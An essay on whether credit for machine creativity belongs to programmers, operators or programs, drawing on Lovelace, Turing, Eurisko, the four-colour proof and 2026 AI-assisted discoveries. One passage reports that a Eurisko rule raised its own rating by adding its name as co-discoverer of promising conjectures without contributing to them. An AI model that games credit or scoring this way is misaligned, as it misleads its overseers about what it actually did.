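# Does Machine Creativity Belong to the Programmer or the Program?

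## What are we asking when we ask who made a machine's output?

Machine creativity is when computer programs produce things that people would call creative if a person had made them, such as proofs, game strategies, molecules and pictures. Arguments over whose achievements these are go back to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, could originate nothing. The question is usually whether the achievement belongs to the program or to its programmer, meaning whoever wrote the program or designed its training, but recent cases have more candidates.

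In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt and got back a proof of a 60-year-old conjecture. The proof took a route that nobody working on the problem had tried. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* credited Price with solving the problem and the model with making the new connection. It also quoted Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who then reworked the argument, as saying, "We have discovered a new way to think about large numbers." The article therefore credits Price, the model, and Tao's "we" with the discovery, and each attribution is defensible.

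### Origination, credit and answerability

They can all be defensible because "whose is it?" combines three questions. The first is about origination, or where the new thing in the output came from. This is a matter of causal history, which a good enough record could in principle settle. The second is about credit, the recognition someone deserves for an achievement. Helping to cause a result is not enough to earn credit, since even the electrician who wired the data centre helped to cause Price's proof. The third is about answerability, or who has to explain the result, correct it if it is wrong and take the consequences. A person can take on that duty simply by signing.

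*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that calling someone an author attaches recognition, credit and responsibility to one person at once. Ordinary talk of authors therefore hides the differences between the three, which does no harm when a novelist works alone.

Even when only people are involved, asking who made something can mean asking who had the idea, who deserves credit, or who is responsible for errors. Suppose a supervisor gives a doctoral student an open problem and the student comes back with a proof. The student had the decisive idea and gets most of the credit for the theorem, though the supervisor earns some for picking a problem that was both open and within reach. If a referee finds a gap, the student has to repair it. If the two published jointly, the supervisor is also responsible for the gap, even if it is in a step she would never have thought of.

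A real example comes from the same corner of mathematics as Price's proof. A primitive set is a collection of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Paul Erdős defined a score for such sets and conjectured that the set of all primes has the highest one. Jared Duker Lichtman proved this in his doctoral thesis in 2022. Mathematicians still call it Erdős's conjecture, so Erdős keeps the credit for the question. But he can't be answerable for the proof, because that requires someone who can be asked to fix a hole in it, and he died in 1996.

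A program may originate something that nobody expects it to answer for. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) would give an AI system substantive scientific credit where there is evidence that it supplied the essential hypothesis, devised the decisive experiment or proof and arrived at the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it. It treats legal responsibility as a separate matter. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) treats authorship as a position of accountability, and argues that producing an outcome differs from judging why it deserves a place in the work. These positions conflict much less than they appear to, because the first concerns credit for a discovery and the second concerns who is accountable for the result.

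Nor does a name on a list of discoverers establish where the discovery came from. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, invented concepts and rules of thumb, and stored with each of them a label naming its creator. At first every label read "Lenat", according to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*; as the program ran, more and more of them named the rule that had generated the entry. Then one newly generated rule climbed almost to the top of Eurisko's scale of usefulness. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), describes looking into it and finding that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, the rule added its own name to the discoverers. It had contributed nothing else. (Heads of laboratories have been known to do the same.)

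### Who could have a share

Six kinds of contributor appear in both Price's proof and Eurisko's best-known success. In 1981 Lenat had Eurisko design a fleet for Traveller, a war game with a rulebook of over a hundred pages and an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. Most entrants in the national tournament brought about 20 large ships with one huge gun each. Eurisko's fleet won with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

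| Contributor | Erdős problem #1196 (2026) | Eurisko's fleet (1981) |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever posed the problem | Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi, in 1966 | The tournament's organisers |
| The programmer | OpenAI's developers | Lenat |
| Authors of earlier work or training data | Lichtman, who held the previous best bound; the mathematicians behind the formula that the proof uses; the writers of the model's training text | The writers of the game's rules |
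| The operator, who sets a finished program its task | Price | Lenat |
| The program | GPT-5.4 Pro | Eurisko |
| Whoever checked the result and saw its value | Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who saw that it was special; Lichtman and Tao, who made sense of it and shortened it | Lenat, every morning, after a night of simulated battles |

Lenat appears three times in the right-hand column. "Programmer or program?" was close to a complete question for Eurisko because the programmer also ran the program and did most of the checking. In the Erdős case, different people did those jobs. The resulting paper, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), has eight human authors, including Price, and describes its method as "suggested from output of GPT-5.4 Pro". Neither the model nor the three people who posed the problem are authors, although Physics World's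 *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) argues that posing a good problem takes a broader range of skills than solving one.

A list of contributors does not show how large each one's share was. Lenat put the split for the tournament win at "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko", and added that neither party could have won alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* asks, among other things, whether the discovery would probably have failed to occur without the machine's part. Such a test can show that a contribution mattered, but it cannot rank two contributions that were both necessary, so it cannot tell us whether Lenat's 60/40 split is right.

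*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study of a physicist supervising an AI agent that wrote scientific software, proposes weighing contributions by how hard they are to replace. The agent put in most of the working time, but the physicist stepped in decisively three times, to redesign the architecture, reject a bogus calibration fix and identify the correct formula. No agent in the study could have replaced him in these steps, so by this rule he remains the author. By the same rule, the operator in the case of problem #1196 has a weak claim to authorship. Price has said that he didn't know what the problem was when he entered it, and anybody with the same subscription could have pasted in the same text. The experts have a somewhat stronger claim, since by Lichtman's account the raw output was "quite poor" and someone had to work out what it meant.

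The rule has an odd result for the people whose writing and pictures went into the training data. Any one of them could be replaced, but there would be no model without them as a group. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, give the example of a computer-generated landscape that depicts no particular place but still depends on countless images of real ones. Generative models also keep no citation links to their training data, so the largest group of contributors is the least likely to be named. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) warns that the originators of an idea may go uncredited in work that uses it.

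### Calculators, search programs and learning programs

How much is left for the program to have contributed depends on what sort of program it is.

A calculator follows a procedure that its programmer has fully specified. Given 17 × 23, it returns 391, and anyone who knows long multiplication can reach the same answer on paper. The user may not have known the answer, but the calculator never has several answers to choose from.

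Search programs, such as chess engines and automated theorem provers, generate candidates and test them. The programmer defines what counts as a legal candidate, which fixes the search space, the set of all solutions the program could in principle produce and test. The programmer also supplies an objective, the score by which an evaluator rates each candidate, and usually some heuristics, rules of thumb that steer the search toward promising candidates without guaranteeing success. In Traveller, a ship had 50 parameters with about 10 values each, which gives about 10^50 possible ships, and a fleet could contain up to a hundred ships. Lenat specified that space but can have examined only a tiny fraction of it.

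A learning program gets much of its behaviour from training. The programmer writes a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the learned parameters, until the program's outputs score well on examples. Nobody sets those numbers by hand. GPT-5.4 Pro is a learning program, as are the image generators that Klowden and Tao discuss.

Real systems mix the types. Eurisko searched, but it also turned the results of its simulated battles into new heuristics, which it used to guide further searches.

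### New to whom?

Whether the output of such programs is creative depends on how we define creativity. The definition with the most influence on research into computer creativity comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are "new, surprising, and valuable". She treats it as a matter of degree, so the sensible question is how creative an idea is and in which ways. Surprise also varies in strength. An idea may be merely improbable, it may turn out to belong to a familiar style in which nobody expected it, or it may have seemed impossible until someone had it.

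Value requires a judge, and the judge need not be whoever produced the novelty. Boden describes programs that breed coloured images by making random changes to their own rules, while a person, sometimes a gallery visitor, picks the most pleasing images to breed from. Making random changes is easy, but stating our aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to do the picking is hard. In fields with firmer criteria, such as molecular design, evolutionary programs can often apply the standard themselves. A gallery visitor who chooses at every generation supplies part of what makes the final image creative on Boden's definition, despite not having drawn it. Some philosophers add the condition that only something acting on its own intentions can be creative. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, attribute the common reluctance to call image generators creative to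 this condition.

"New" also has two senses. Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if as far as anyone knows nobody has had it before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but many P-creative ideas are centuries old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of Newton, whose invention of calculus was creative even if Leibniz had invented it first, because it was new to Newton.

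Calling a program's output "new to the maker" assumes that we already know who the maker is. AM, Lenat's predecessor to Eurisko, started from 115 concepts in elementary set theory and arrived at arithmetic and then at the prime numbers. Lenat already knew about primes, but he had not put them into the program. Arriving at them therefore looks like P-creativity if we count AM as the maker, but not if we count Lenat.

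A dispute in September 2026 involved both kinds of novelty. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that about 950 of its AI agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and that one had spotted a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, a possible relative of the machinery used in gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his group had been studying the same system for four years but had not yet published, and that it had shared key findings with Claude while using it for code and drafts. He told the Irish Times, in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that he worried about whether this material had been used to train later models. Anthropic said that it knew of no earlier published work on the system and that Claude was not trained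 on any user transcripts. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that his work had been used.

If Mestre's dates are right, the finding was not new in history, however Claude reached it. It is harder to tell whether it was new to Claude. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. She thinks we should call the remark truly imaginative unless an adult had been dropping the key ideas into the conversation beforehand. Mestre suspects that he supplied Claude with the key ideas in a similar way. If Anthropic is right about its training data, the agents reached the finding independently of him, roughly as Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus.

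Outsiders cannot yet check whether a discovery credited to a machine was the machine's own. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that researchers preserve prompts, retrieved information, intermediate hypotheses and human interventions, because without them a machine's discovery may be impossible to tell from a human discovery that a machine has reworded. According to Scripps News in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists say that they asked for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme family, but their write-up does not give the exact prompts.

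## Can a program produce anything its programmer did not put into it?

The best-known reason for doubting that a machine could discover anything comes from Lovelace's notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine. Babbage lectured on the engine in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French. Lovelace translated it in 1843 and added long notes, working closely with Babbage. Because there is no finished engine to examine, the notes are the most comprehensive description of its more advanced powers, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*.

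Lovelace opens Note G of *Notes by the Translator* by warning against exaggerated ideas of what the Analytical Engine could do. She writes that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her account, it can do whatever "we know how to order it to perform", and its purpose is to help us use what we already know.

The first claim here is that the machine originates nothing, which is about where new things come from. The second is that the machine does only what we know how to order, which is about the instructions we can write. The word "only" is not in Lovelace's sentence, but Turing and many later readers added it, and the sentences around hers support that reading. People often treat the second claim as the reason for the first.

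Lovelace's own notes show why this is a poor reason. To order a calculation, we have to know the steps but not the result. She points out in Note F that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, and that it might reach results too laborious for people. Her example is a list of about 295 published figures for disturbances in the Moon's orbit. Astronomers' calculations agreed exactly on only about a third of them. Note G itself ends with a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in many areas of mathematics. The engine computes each number from the earlier ones and can continue indefinitely, so it would eventually print a number that no one had ever seen. Lovelace even thought it might compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form.

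So she can't have meant that the engine would only produce results we had already worked out. More plausibly, she meant that we supply the methods and the engine derives their results. That leaves open whether deriving results can ever count as originating something.

Mumford and Ventura, in *The man behind the curtain*, describe a cruder version of her remark, the widespread belief that a program can only do what its programmer knows how to do, though much faster. Anyone who believes this will attribute a program's apparent creativity to its programmer. They surveyed 75 Reddit users, 26 software engineers, and 37 computer science professors and graduate students. They expected the academics to be the most optimistic about creative computers, but the academics were somewhat more sceptical than the other groups. Some respondents said that they would be convinced only by behaviour that was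 "not a result of programming", which no program could provide.

The belief that a program cannot outperform its programmers is false, since the engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue could not have beaten Garry Kasparov themselves. As Bozenhard points out in *Criss-Crossing Creativity*, Lovelace did not hold this belief. Her remark is about what we know how to order a machine to do, and the engineers did know how to order a machine to play chess.

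### Turing's replies

Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, discussed Lovelace's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as one of nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He first pointed out that although Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could originate anything, this didn't show that no machine could. He added that if any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could too, given enough storage and speed, because it could imitate that computer.

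He then considers different wordings of the objection. One is that a machine can never do anything "really new". He responds by asking who can be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known principles.

Turing rejects the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He says machines surprise him all the time, mostly because he works out what to expect hurriedly and carelessly. For example, he might assume that the voltage is the same in two places, forget that he assumed it, and be astonished by the result. He expects his critic to reply that the surprise comes from a creative act in Turing's own mind and does the machine no credit. He answers that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the cause is a person or a book.

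He next explains why people think machines can't surprise us. Philosophers and mathematicians, he says, tend to assume that when a fact enters a mind, all of its consequences enter at the same moment. The assumption is false, though often convenient. Someone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon without learning whether White can always force a win. Without this assumption, we can no longer say that there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

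Turing's last reply comes at the end of the paper, where he proposes writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. The teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas in an ordinary computation we aim to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thinks this makes it strange to claim that machines can do only what we know how to order them to do. He also explains how a machine's rules can change when it learns, even though fixed rules govern everything it does. He says the rules that change are temporary and the permanent rules govern how they change, which he compares with the Constitution of the United States.

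### Surprise is not origination

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Turing answered Lovelace's point about originality by discussing surprise, which she never mentions. A rainbow can surprise me without originating anything, and a brilliant friend's original theorem may not surprise me at all.

She is right, and Turing's voltage example weakens his case, since a surprise of that kind only shows that he was careless. Delacroix calls such surprises trivial and contrasts them with the ones that make us revise our understanding of something. She quotes a 1951 BBC broadcast in which Turing said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting and unanticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine "had originated something". Delacroix replies that a mother often can't predict what her toddler will do next, and we don't call the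 toddler original for that reason.

Turing's appeal to surprise therefore fails, but his other replies are stronger. His remark about teaching, which doesn't depend on surprise, shows that we can't require a machine's work to be free of outside influence when no person's work is. A machine might still fall short of people in some other way.

Turing's point about consequences also still holds, though he used it only to explain why people think machines can't surprise us. He rejects the assumption that programmers already have everything that follows from their instructions. Anyone who argues that the machine added nothing because its output was already implicit in the program is making that assumption.

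In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move, known as "move 37", that overturned strategic assumptions widely shared by experts. Delacroix argues that the program only made available what we were already acquainted with, because the move was one of the many that the rules allow, and that the experts originated something when they saw what the move meant. But no expert knew the move's merits before AlphaGo played it. The rules also allow every good move that a human master has ever played, and we don't conclude that the masters originated nothing.

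Her better argument is that originating something takes an effort to interpret other people's expectations and challenge them in a way that they can still understand. On this view, AlphaGo originated nothing because it makes no such effort, and this would be just as true if it had no programmer.

The reply about learning is the strongest objection to the claim that a machine does only what we know how to order, because a teacher who doesn't know what is going on inside the pupil didn't know how to order it. Delacroix accepts that learning gives a machine some independence, like that of a schoolchild who has mastered long division. But she denies that it lets a machine question the rules it works under, so she still holds that machines originate nothing.

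### The determinist argument

A determined critic can answer that somebody wrote the learning procedure too. Marks (2022), in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, admits that computer programs sometimes surprise him, but holds that their answers "always result from their programming". We can turn this thought into an argument:

1. A program and its input together fix the output.
2. The programmer fixed the program.
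3. Whoever fixes the thing that produces an output is the source of whatever is new in it.
4. So whatever is new in the output came from the programmer.

Step 3 usually goes unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Step 1 is roughly true of digital computers. Some programs draw random numbers, as Turing recommended for learning machines, but we can count the draws as part of the input. However, the programmer often doesn't supply the input. If fixing the output is what matters, Price's prompt gives him a share in the proof that GPT-5.4 Pro produced. Step 2 fits hand-written programs much better than learning programs, whose learned parameters no programmer writes. Step 3 is wrong even for a program that needs no input and was written entirely by one person.

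The axioms that mathematicians ordinarily use settled the truth of Erdős's conjecture about primitive sets long before Erdős thought of it, yet we credit the proof to Lichtman and not to the people who wrote down the axioms. Axioms do leave open which theorems anyone will prove, whereas a program produces one particular output. But a good student could write a program that runs through every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and prints each one that is a valid proof from the axioms. Given unlimited time, it would print a proof of every theorem that follows from those axioms, in an order that the code completely determines. By step 3, the student would be the source of all these theorems, including ones that nobody else will think of for 300 years.

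That can't be right. It would be almost as odd to call this program a great mathematician, since it can't tell an important theorem from a trivial one. So refuting the determinist argument shows only that we can't settle where an idea came from by pointing out who fixed the output. It doesn't show that the program deserves credit for the discovery.

Step 3 has equally strange results for people. If genes, upbringing and circumstances fix everything a person does, then the source of Lichtman's proof is his parents and teachers, or whatever fixed them. Mumford and Ventura similarly remark that even creative people could be said to follow a complex set of chemical and psychological instructions. Bozenhard applies the comparison to the complaint that machines can't be creative because they depend on people for data and equipment. Human artists also depend on other people's work and on tools,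 since Picasso studied Cézanne before he changed painting and Velázquez needed a brush.

Someone who accepts all this and says that nobody originates anything must include programmers, who also had parents and teachers. Anyone who uses the determinist argument needs a reason for tracing the output back to the programmer and no further.

### Does it matter that programs have a purpose?

A good candidate for such a reason is that programmers design programs for a purpose, while nobody designs people. A programmer writes a program to get certain outputs, but Lichtman's parents did not choose his genes to get a theorem about primitive sets. Similarly, when a clock keeps good time, we praise the clockmaker, not the clockmaker's parents. Perhaps we should trace an output back only as far as the last person who was aiming at it.

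This is the best reply to the charge that the determinist argument proves too much, because it points to a real difference. But people can only aim at what they have thought of. Lenat wanted Eurisko to design a winning fleet. He wasn't aiming at the swarm of slow ships it came up with, because he hadn't thought of that design. His purpose earns him some of the credit for winning, but it can't make him the source of an idea he didn't have.

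Besides, some people are brought up for a purpose. László Polgár set out to raise prodigies and trained his three daughters in chess from early childhood. One, Judit, became the strongest woman player in history. We can credit him with a remarkable upbringing without crediting him with the moves Judit played.

If Polgár had discovered a brilliant combination and arranged Judit's training so that she would one day play it, we would say the combination was his, because he had the idea first and chose the training to lead to it. We can ask the same questions about a program. Did the programmer already have this output in mind? Did they write the program as they did because it would produce this output?

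For one program the answer is clearly yes. Mumford and Ventura told 35 people that a creative artificial intelligence would make analogies for them. In the simplest version participants pressed a button, and in another they picked two nouns from short lists. In both, the program retrieved an analogy that a person had written beforehand, such as one saying that cats are like lawnmowers, "temperamental and destructive". A loading screen made it look as if the computer were composing the analogy. In the last version participants could type in any two concepts, and the same writer, hidden behind a partition, typed the replies.

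Participants then divided the creativity between programmer and program, on a scale from 1 (all programmer) to 5 (all program). The averages were 2.25 for the button, 2.46 for the lists and 3.1 for free typing. So the program got the most credit in the version where it did the least. Thirty-five people is a small sample, but the result suggests that it is hard to tell from the outside whether someone put an output into a program. Participants who came across the same analogy twice always rated the system's creativity as low. They judged better than the others, since a repeated analogy is good evidence of a stored list.

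Nobody put Eurisko's fleet into the program the way the writer put in the lawnmower, so in this sense a program can certainly produce something its programmer did not put into it. But this is a very low bar for origination, because a calculator meets it too. Its designers never thought about most of the sums it will do.

### What if the designer can't explain the output?

Some philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a stricter test. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci criticize the Turing test, which a computer passes if an interrogator can't tell its typed answers from a person's. They think it encourages trickery, since the people who build such systems know they have only tried to fool the interrogator. Their test depends instead on the designer, who is much harder to fool.

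To pass the test described by Gajewska (2025) in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, a program must produce an output by a process it could repeat, and its designer must be unable to explain how it did so. Requiring repeatability excludes flukes such as hardware faults. Mumford and Ventura add that the designer gets ample time to find an explanation, so being briefly puzzled is not enough. Bringsjord and Ferrucci's own storytelling program, Brutus, fails because they chose its themes, such as betrayal, and worked them out in advance, so they can explain its output.

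Whether a program passes Bringsjord's test depends on what counts as an explanation. The developers of a large language model can describe every arithmetical operation that led to a proof, but they usually can't say why those operations led to that proof. If describing the operations is enough, no ordinary program will ever pass, but if an explanation must also say why they produced the result, language models pass every day. Bringsjord seems to lean toward the first, stricter reading. He told Vice that if intelligence involves truly autonomous free will, it is extremely hard to see how machines are ever going to manage it.

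On the looser reading, a pass may show only that the designer is ignorant. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict new answers from earlier ones. He could have explained the program himself, so it fails the Lovelace test. If he had lost his only copy of the code and forgotten how it worked, he could no longer have explained its answers, and the program would have been closer to passing although nothing about it had changed. We could avoid this by requiring that even an ideal designer, with complete records and unlimited time, be unable to explain the output. But such a designer could follow every step, so we would be back to a test that no ordinary program can pass.

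Explaining how a program produced something does not show that the program originated nothing. If historians worked out every step by which Newton arrived at calculus, he would still have invented it.

*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, calls the original test "rather abstract". According to R&D World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl similarly complained that it lacked clear or measurable parameters. In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014), Riedl proposed a version that anyone can score. A judge names a type of work and some constraints in ordinary language, such as a ghost story set on a submarine in which nobody dies. A referee checks that the task is realistic for an average person. The program passes if the judge agrees that the result is a work of that type and meets the constraints. Each judge keeps setting challenges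 until the program fails one. The program's score is the average number passed per judge, or Σnᵢ/|H|, where nᵢ is the number passed for judge i and |H| is the number of judges. A program that passes two challenges from one judge and six from another scores 4.

Riedl's test is much easier to apply, and a program that could only fetch stored answers would soon run into a request nobody had prepared for. But his conditions don't mention the designer, so a high score shows what a system can produce, not who the ideas came from. For example, Mumford and Ventura's writer, typing behind the partition, could have earned the program an excellent score.

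## What does a search program do that a calculator does not?

We can't tell from a program's output who had the idea, so we have to look at how the program arrived at it. Long multiplication is the simplest case. To multiply 4,837 by 9,216 by the school method, a machine or a child works out one line for each digit of the second number, shifts each line into its column, and adds the four lines to get 44,577,792. No step involves a guess. The programmer didn't need to know the answer, but she knew beforehand that the method would reach it and roughly how many steps it would take.

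Suppose someone gives us the number 8,051 and asks which two smaller numbers multiply to make it. We can try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 22 primes fail, and then 83 works, leaving 97. Checking the answer takes a few seconds, since we only have to multiply 83 by 97, but each failed division only ruled out one prime. The programmer knows how to recognise an answer but has to let the program search for it.

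Computer scientists call this generate and test. If the search space is small, the program can try every possibility, and the programmer can be as sure of success as she was with multiplication. An exhaustive search of a small space is effectively a calculation, though an inefficient one.

The difference matters when the space is too large to search completely, as it was for the 10^50 or so possible ships in Traveller. The programmer then has to give up certainty and rely on heuristics. A chess program might look at captures first, because captures often decide games, and it will sometimes miss a better quiet move. Lenat, in *The Nature of Heuristics*, calls heuristics "compiled hindsight". A heuristic is useful because somebody, often long before the program existed, learned what tends to work. When a heuristic search succeeds, some of the credit may therefore belong to people who never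 saw the problem.

### How much of the search did the programmer do?

For a small puzzle, we can measure the programmer's contribution. The eight-queens puzzle is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, a column or a diagonal. There are 4,426,165,368 ways to place eight queens on 64 squares, and 92 of them are solutions, so a random placement has about one chance in 48 million of being right.

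We can measure the narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Finding a number from 1 to 8 takes three yes-or-no questions, or three bits. Narrowing all the placements to the 92 solutions takes log₂(4,426,165,368 / 92), or about 25.5 bits.

A sensible programmer would spare the program most of that work. Since no two queens can share a row or column, each of the eight rows and eight columns must hold exactly one queen. The program can therefore represent a placement as the numbers 1 to 8 in some order, with the first number giving the column of the queen in row 1, the second the column of the queen in row 2, and so on. That leaves 8! = 40,320 candidates, which include every solution.

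| What the program may propose | Candidates | Narrowing left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Any eight squares | 4,426,165,368 | 25.5 bits |
| One queen in each row | 16,777,216 | 17.5 bits |
| One queen in each row and column | 40,320 | 8.8 bits |

By choosing the last representation, the programmer did about 16.7 of the 25.5 bits of narrowing before the program ran. Crediting 65% of the solution to the programmer and 35% to the program on that basis may only sound more scientific than Lenat's 60/40 split for the Traveller fleet.

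The programmer's share depends on where we start counting. If we start from boards with any number of queens on them, there are 2^64 possibilities, the total is 57.5 bits, and the programmer's share rises to 85%, even though the program hasn't changed. The search's 8.8 bits also depend on what we count as success. If we want one particular solution rather than any of the 92, the search has to supply 15.3 bits.

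Narrowing also doesn't measure insight. Most people who know how a queen moves can see within a minute that two queens can't share a row or column, yet this observation did most of the narrowing. The search's 8.8 bits depend only on how rare solutions are among the 40,320 candidates. A crude program tests every candidate. A better one fills the board row by row and backs up as soon as two queens attack each other, which rules out every board with the same bad start at once. It finds all 92 solutions after testing 5,508 boards, most of them only partly filled. Both programs do 8.8 bits of narrowing, though the second clearly searches better.

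A programmer who already knows a solution could go further and write a program that prints 2, 4, 6, 8, 3, 1, 7, 5. The output would be correct, but the program would have produced it without any search. The sum is still a useful reminder to ask what the programmer of any program that finds something had ruled out before it started.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved in 1976 that four are enough, using a great deal of computer time. The program that most impressed the two men isn't in the proof, although people often describe the result as a proof by computer.

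Their strategy came from a failed proof by Alfred Kempe about a century earlier. If some maps needed five colours, at least one of them would have the fewest countries. Mathematicians call a pattern of neighbouring countries reducible if it can't occur in such a smallest map. They call a set of patterns unavoidable if every map must contain at least one of them. If every pattern in an unavoidable set is reducible, the smallest five-colour map can't exist, so four colours are always enough.

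Appel and Haken looked for unavoidable sets with a method called discharging. They gave every country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k, so a country with five neighbours had a charge of +1 and one with seven had −1. In the maps that matter for the proof, where every country has at least five neighbours, the charges always add up to 12. They then moved charge from the positive countries to the negative ones according to a fixed rule. This can't change the total, so at least one country must end up positive. A list of all the local patterns in which that can happen is therefore an unavoidable set. The hard part was finding rules for which every pattern on the list is also reducible.

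In the autumn of 1972 Appel and Haken wrote a program to carry out the discharging, and they spent more than two years studying its output, correcting its flaws and improving it. When they checked the early versions by hand, they could always predict how the analysis would go. Then, in early 1975, the program "began to surprise us", as they put it. They compared it to a chess-playing machine. It combined the tricks they had given it into compound strategies, which were often much cleverer than the ones they would have tried. They thought it was showing superiority in "some intellectual areas" as well as in the mechanical parts of the task.

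This is better evidence than the surprises Turing got from careless assumptions about voltages. Appel and Haken had followed the program closely, could predict it for two years, and then judged its new strategies to be better than their own. But they don't describe any of these strategies, so we have to take their word for how clever the strategies were.

Later that year they abandoned the program because every further improvement would have meant rewriting large parts of it. They did the discharging by hand instead, which let them change the procedure wherever problems arose. In December they found that one of their rules was too rigid, and relaxing it helped a lot. By June 1976 they had analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand and made some 500 changes to the procedure.

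Other programs, which they developed with a graduate student named John Koch, tested whether patterns were reducible and were much closer to calculators. Heinrich Heesch had observed years before that one test for reducibility was mechanical enough for a computer, and his student Karl Dürre had programmed it. A positive result proves that a pattern is reducible, but a negative one shows only that this method failed. The final proof contains 1,482 patterns that the computers reduced, and the whole project used 1,200 hours on three machines. The journal's referees checked the discharging from the authors' notes and the reductions with an independent program.

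Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, jokes that the 1976 triumph had "a hint of defeat" because Appel and Haken had a computer do the proof for them. That is fair for the reductions, which nobody could have verified by hand. But the part that required invention was the unavoidable set, and its final version was made by hand. The discarded program still deserves some credit, since what Appel and Haken learned from it went into the proof. They say they perfected some of the crucial ideas through computer experiments.

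### A proof from an imaginary computer

Another mathematical discovery has had the opposite problem, with people crediting a computer for a person's work. The discovery was a proof that if two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles opposite them are equal too. Schoolbooks usually prove this by drawing a line down the middle and comparing the two halves. *From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 2016) opens with a popular account in which a computer found a different proof.

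The different proof needs no extra line. It takes a triangle ABC, with AB equal to AC, and compares it with the same triangle read in the other direction, ACB. Side AB of the first matches side AC of the second, side AC matches side AB, and the angle at A is the same in both. Two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) reports that Deakin looked into the story's origin and found a 1981 New Yorker interview with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In it, Minsky said that he had produced the proof himself "by hand simulation of what a machine might do". Pappus of Alexandria had already found the same proof around the year 320.

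Herbert Gelernter and his colleagues built a geometry program at IBM in the late 1950s. It started from the statement to be proved and worked backwards, looking for other statements that would imply it. Most of these were useless, so Gelernter gave the program a diagram in the form of coordinates. If a statement was false in the diagram, the program dropped it without trying to prove it. Students use the same heuristic in school geometry. The program soon produced more than fifty proofs, and Gelernter's group thought that only the brightest high-school students with the same preparation could have found some of the harder ones.

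Gelernter's fifty proofs came from a machine, but Minsky produced the famous one by hand. That difference would matter less if we had the rules he followed and a record of his steps. Without them, we can't tell whether he applied the rules mechanically, as a machine would have, or went straight to the promising line, as a good mathematician can hardly help doing.

There is still a case for the imaginary machine. People tend to compare two different triangles, but a program that tries every pair will also compare a triangle with its own mirror image unless somebody forbids it. If a machine had found Pappus's proof, it might have done so because its programmer left out a human habit, and it would be strange to credit the programmer with an insight for that omission.

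### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. It looked at its legal moves, its opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. Where it stopped searching a line, it scored the position on features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Then it worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move, to find the move with the best guaranteed score. It could examine around 200 million positions a second.

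The engineers could reasonably hope for a win because they knew how deeply the machine searched and how it had done against other strong players. But they couldn't predict its moves. If they had been able to, they could have beaten Kasparov without it. Similarly, I can be confident that a taxi driver will get me to the station without knowing which streets she'll take.

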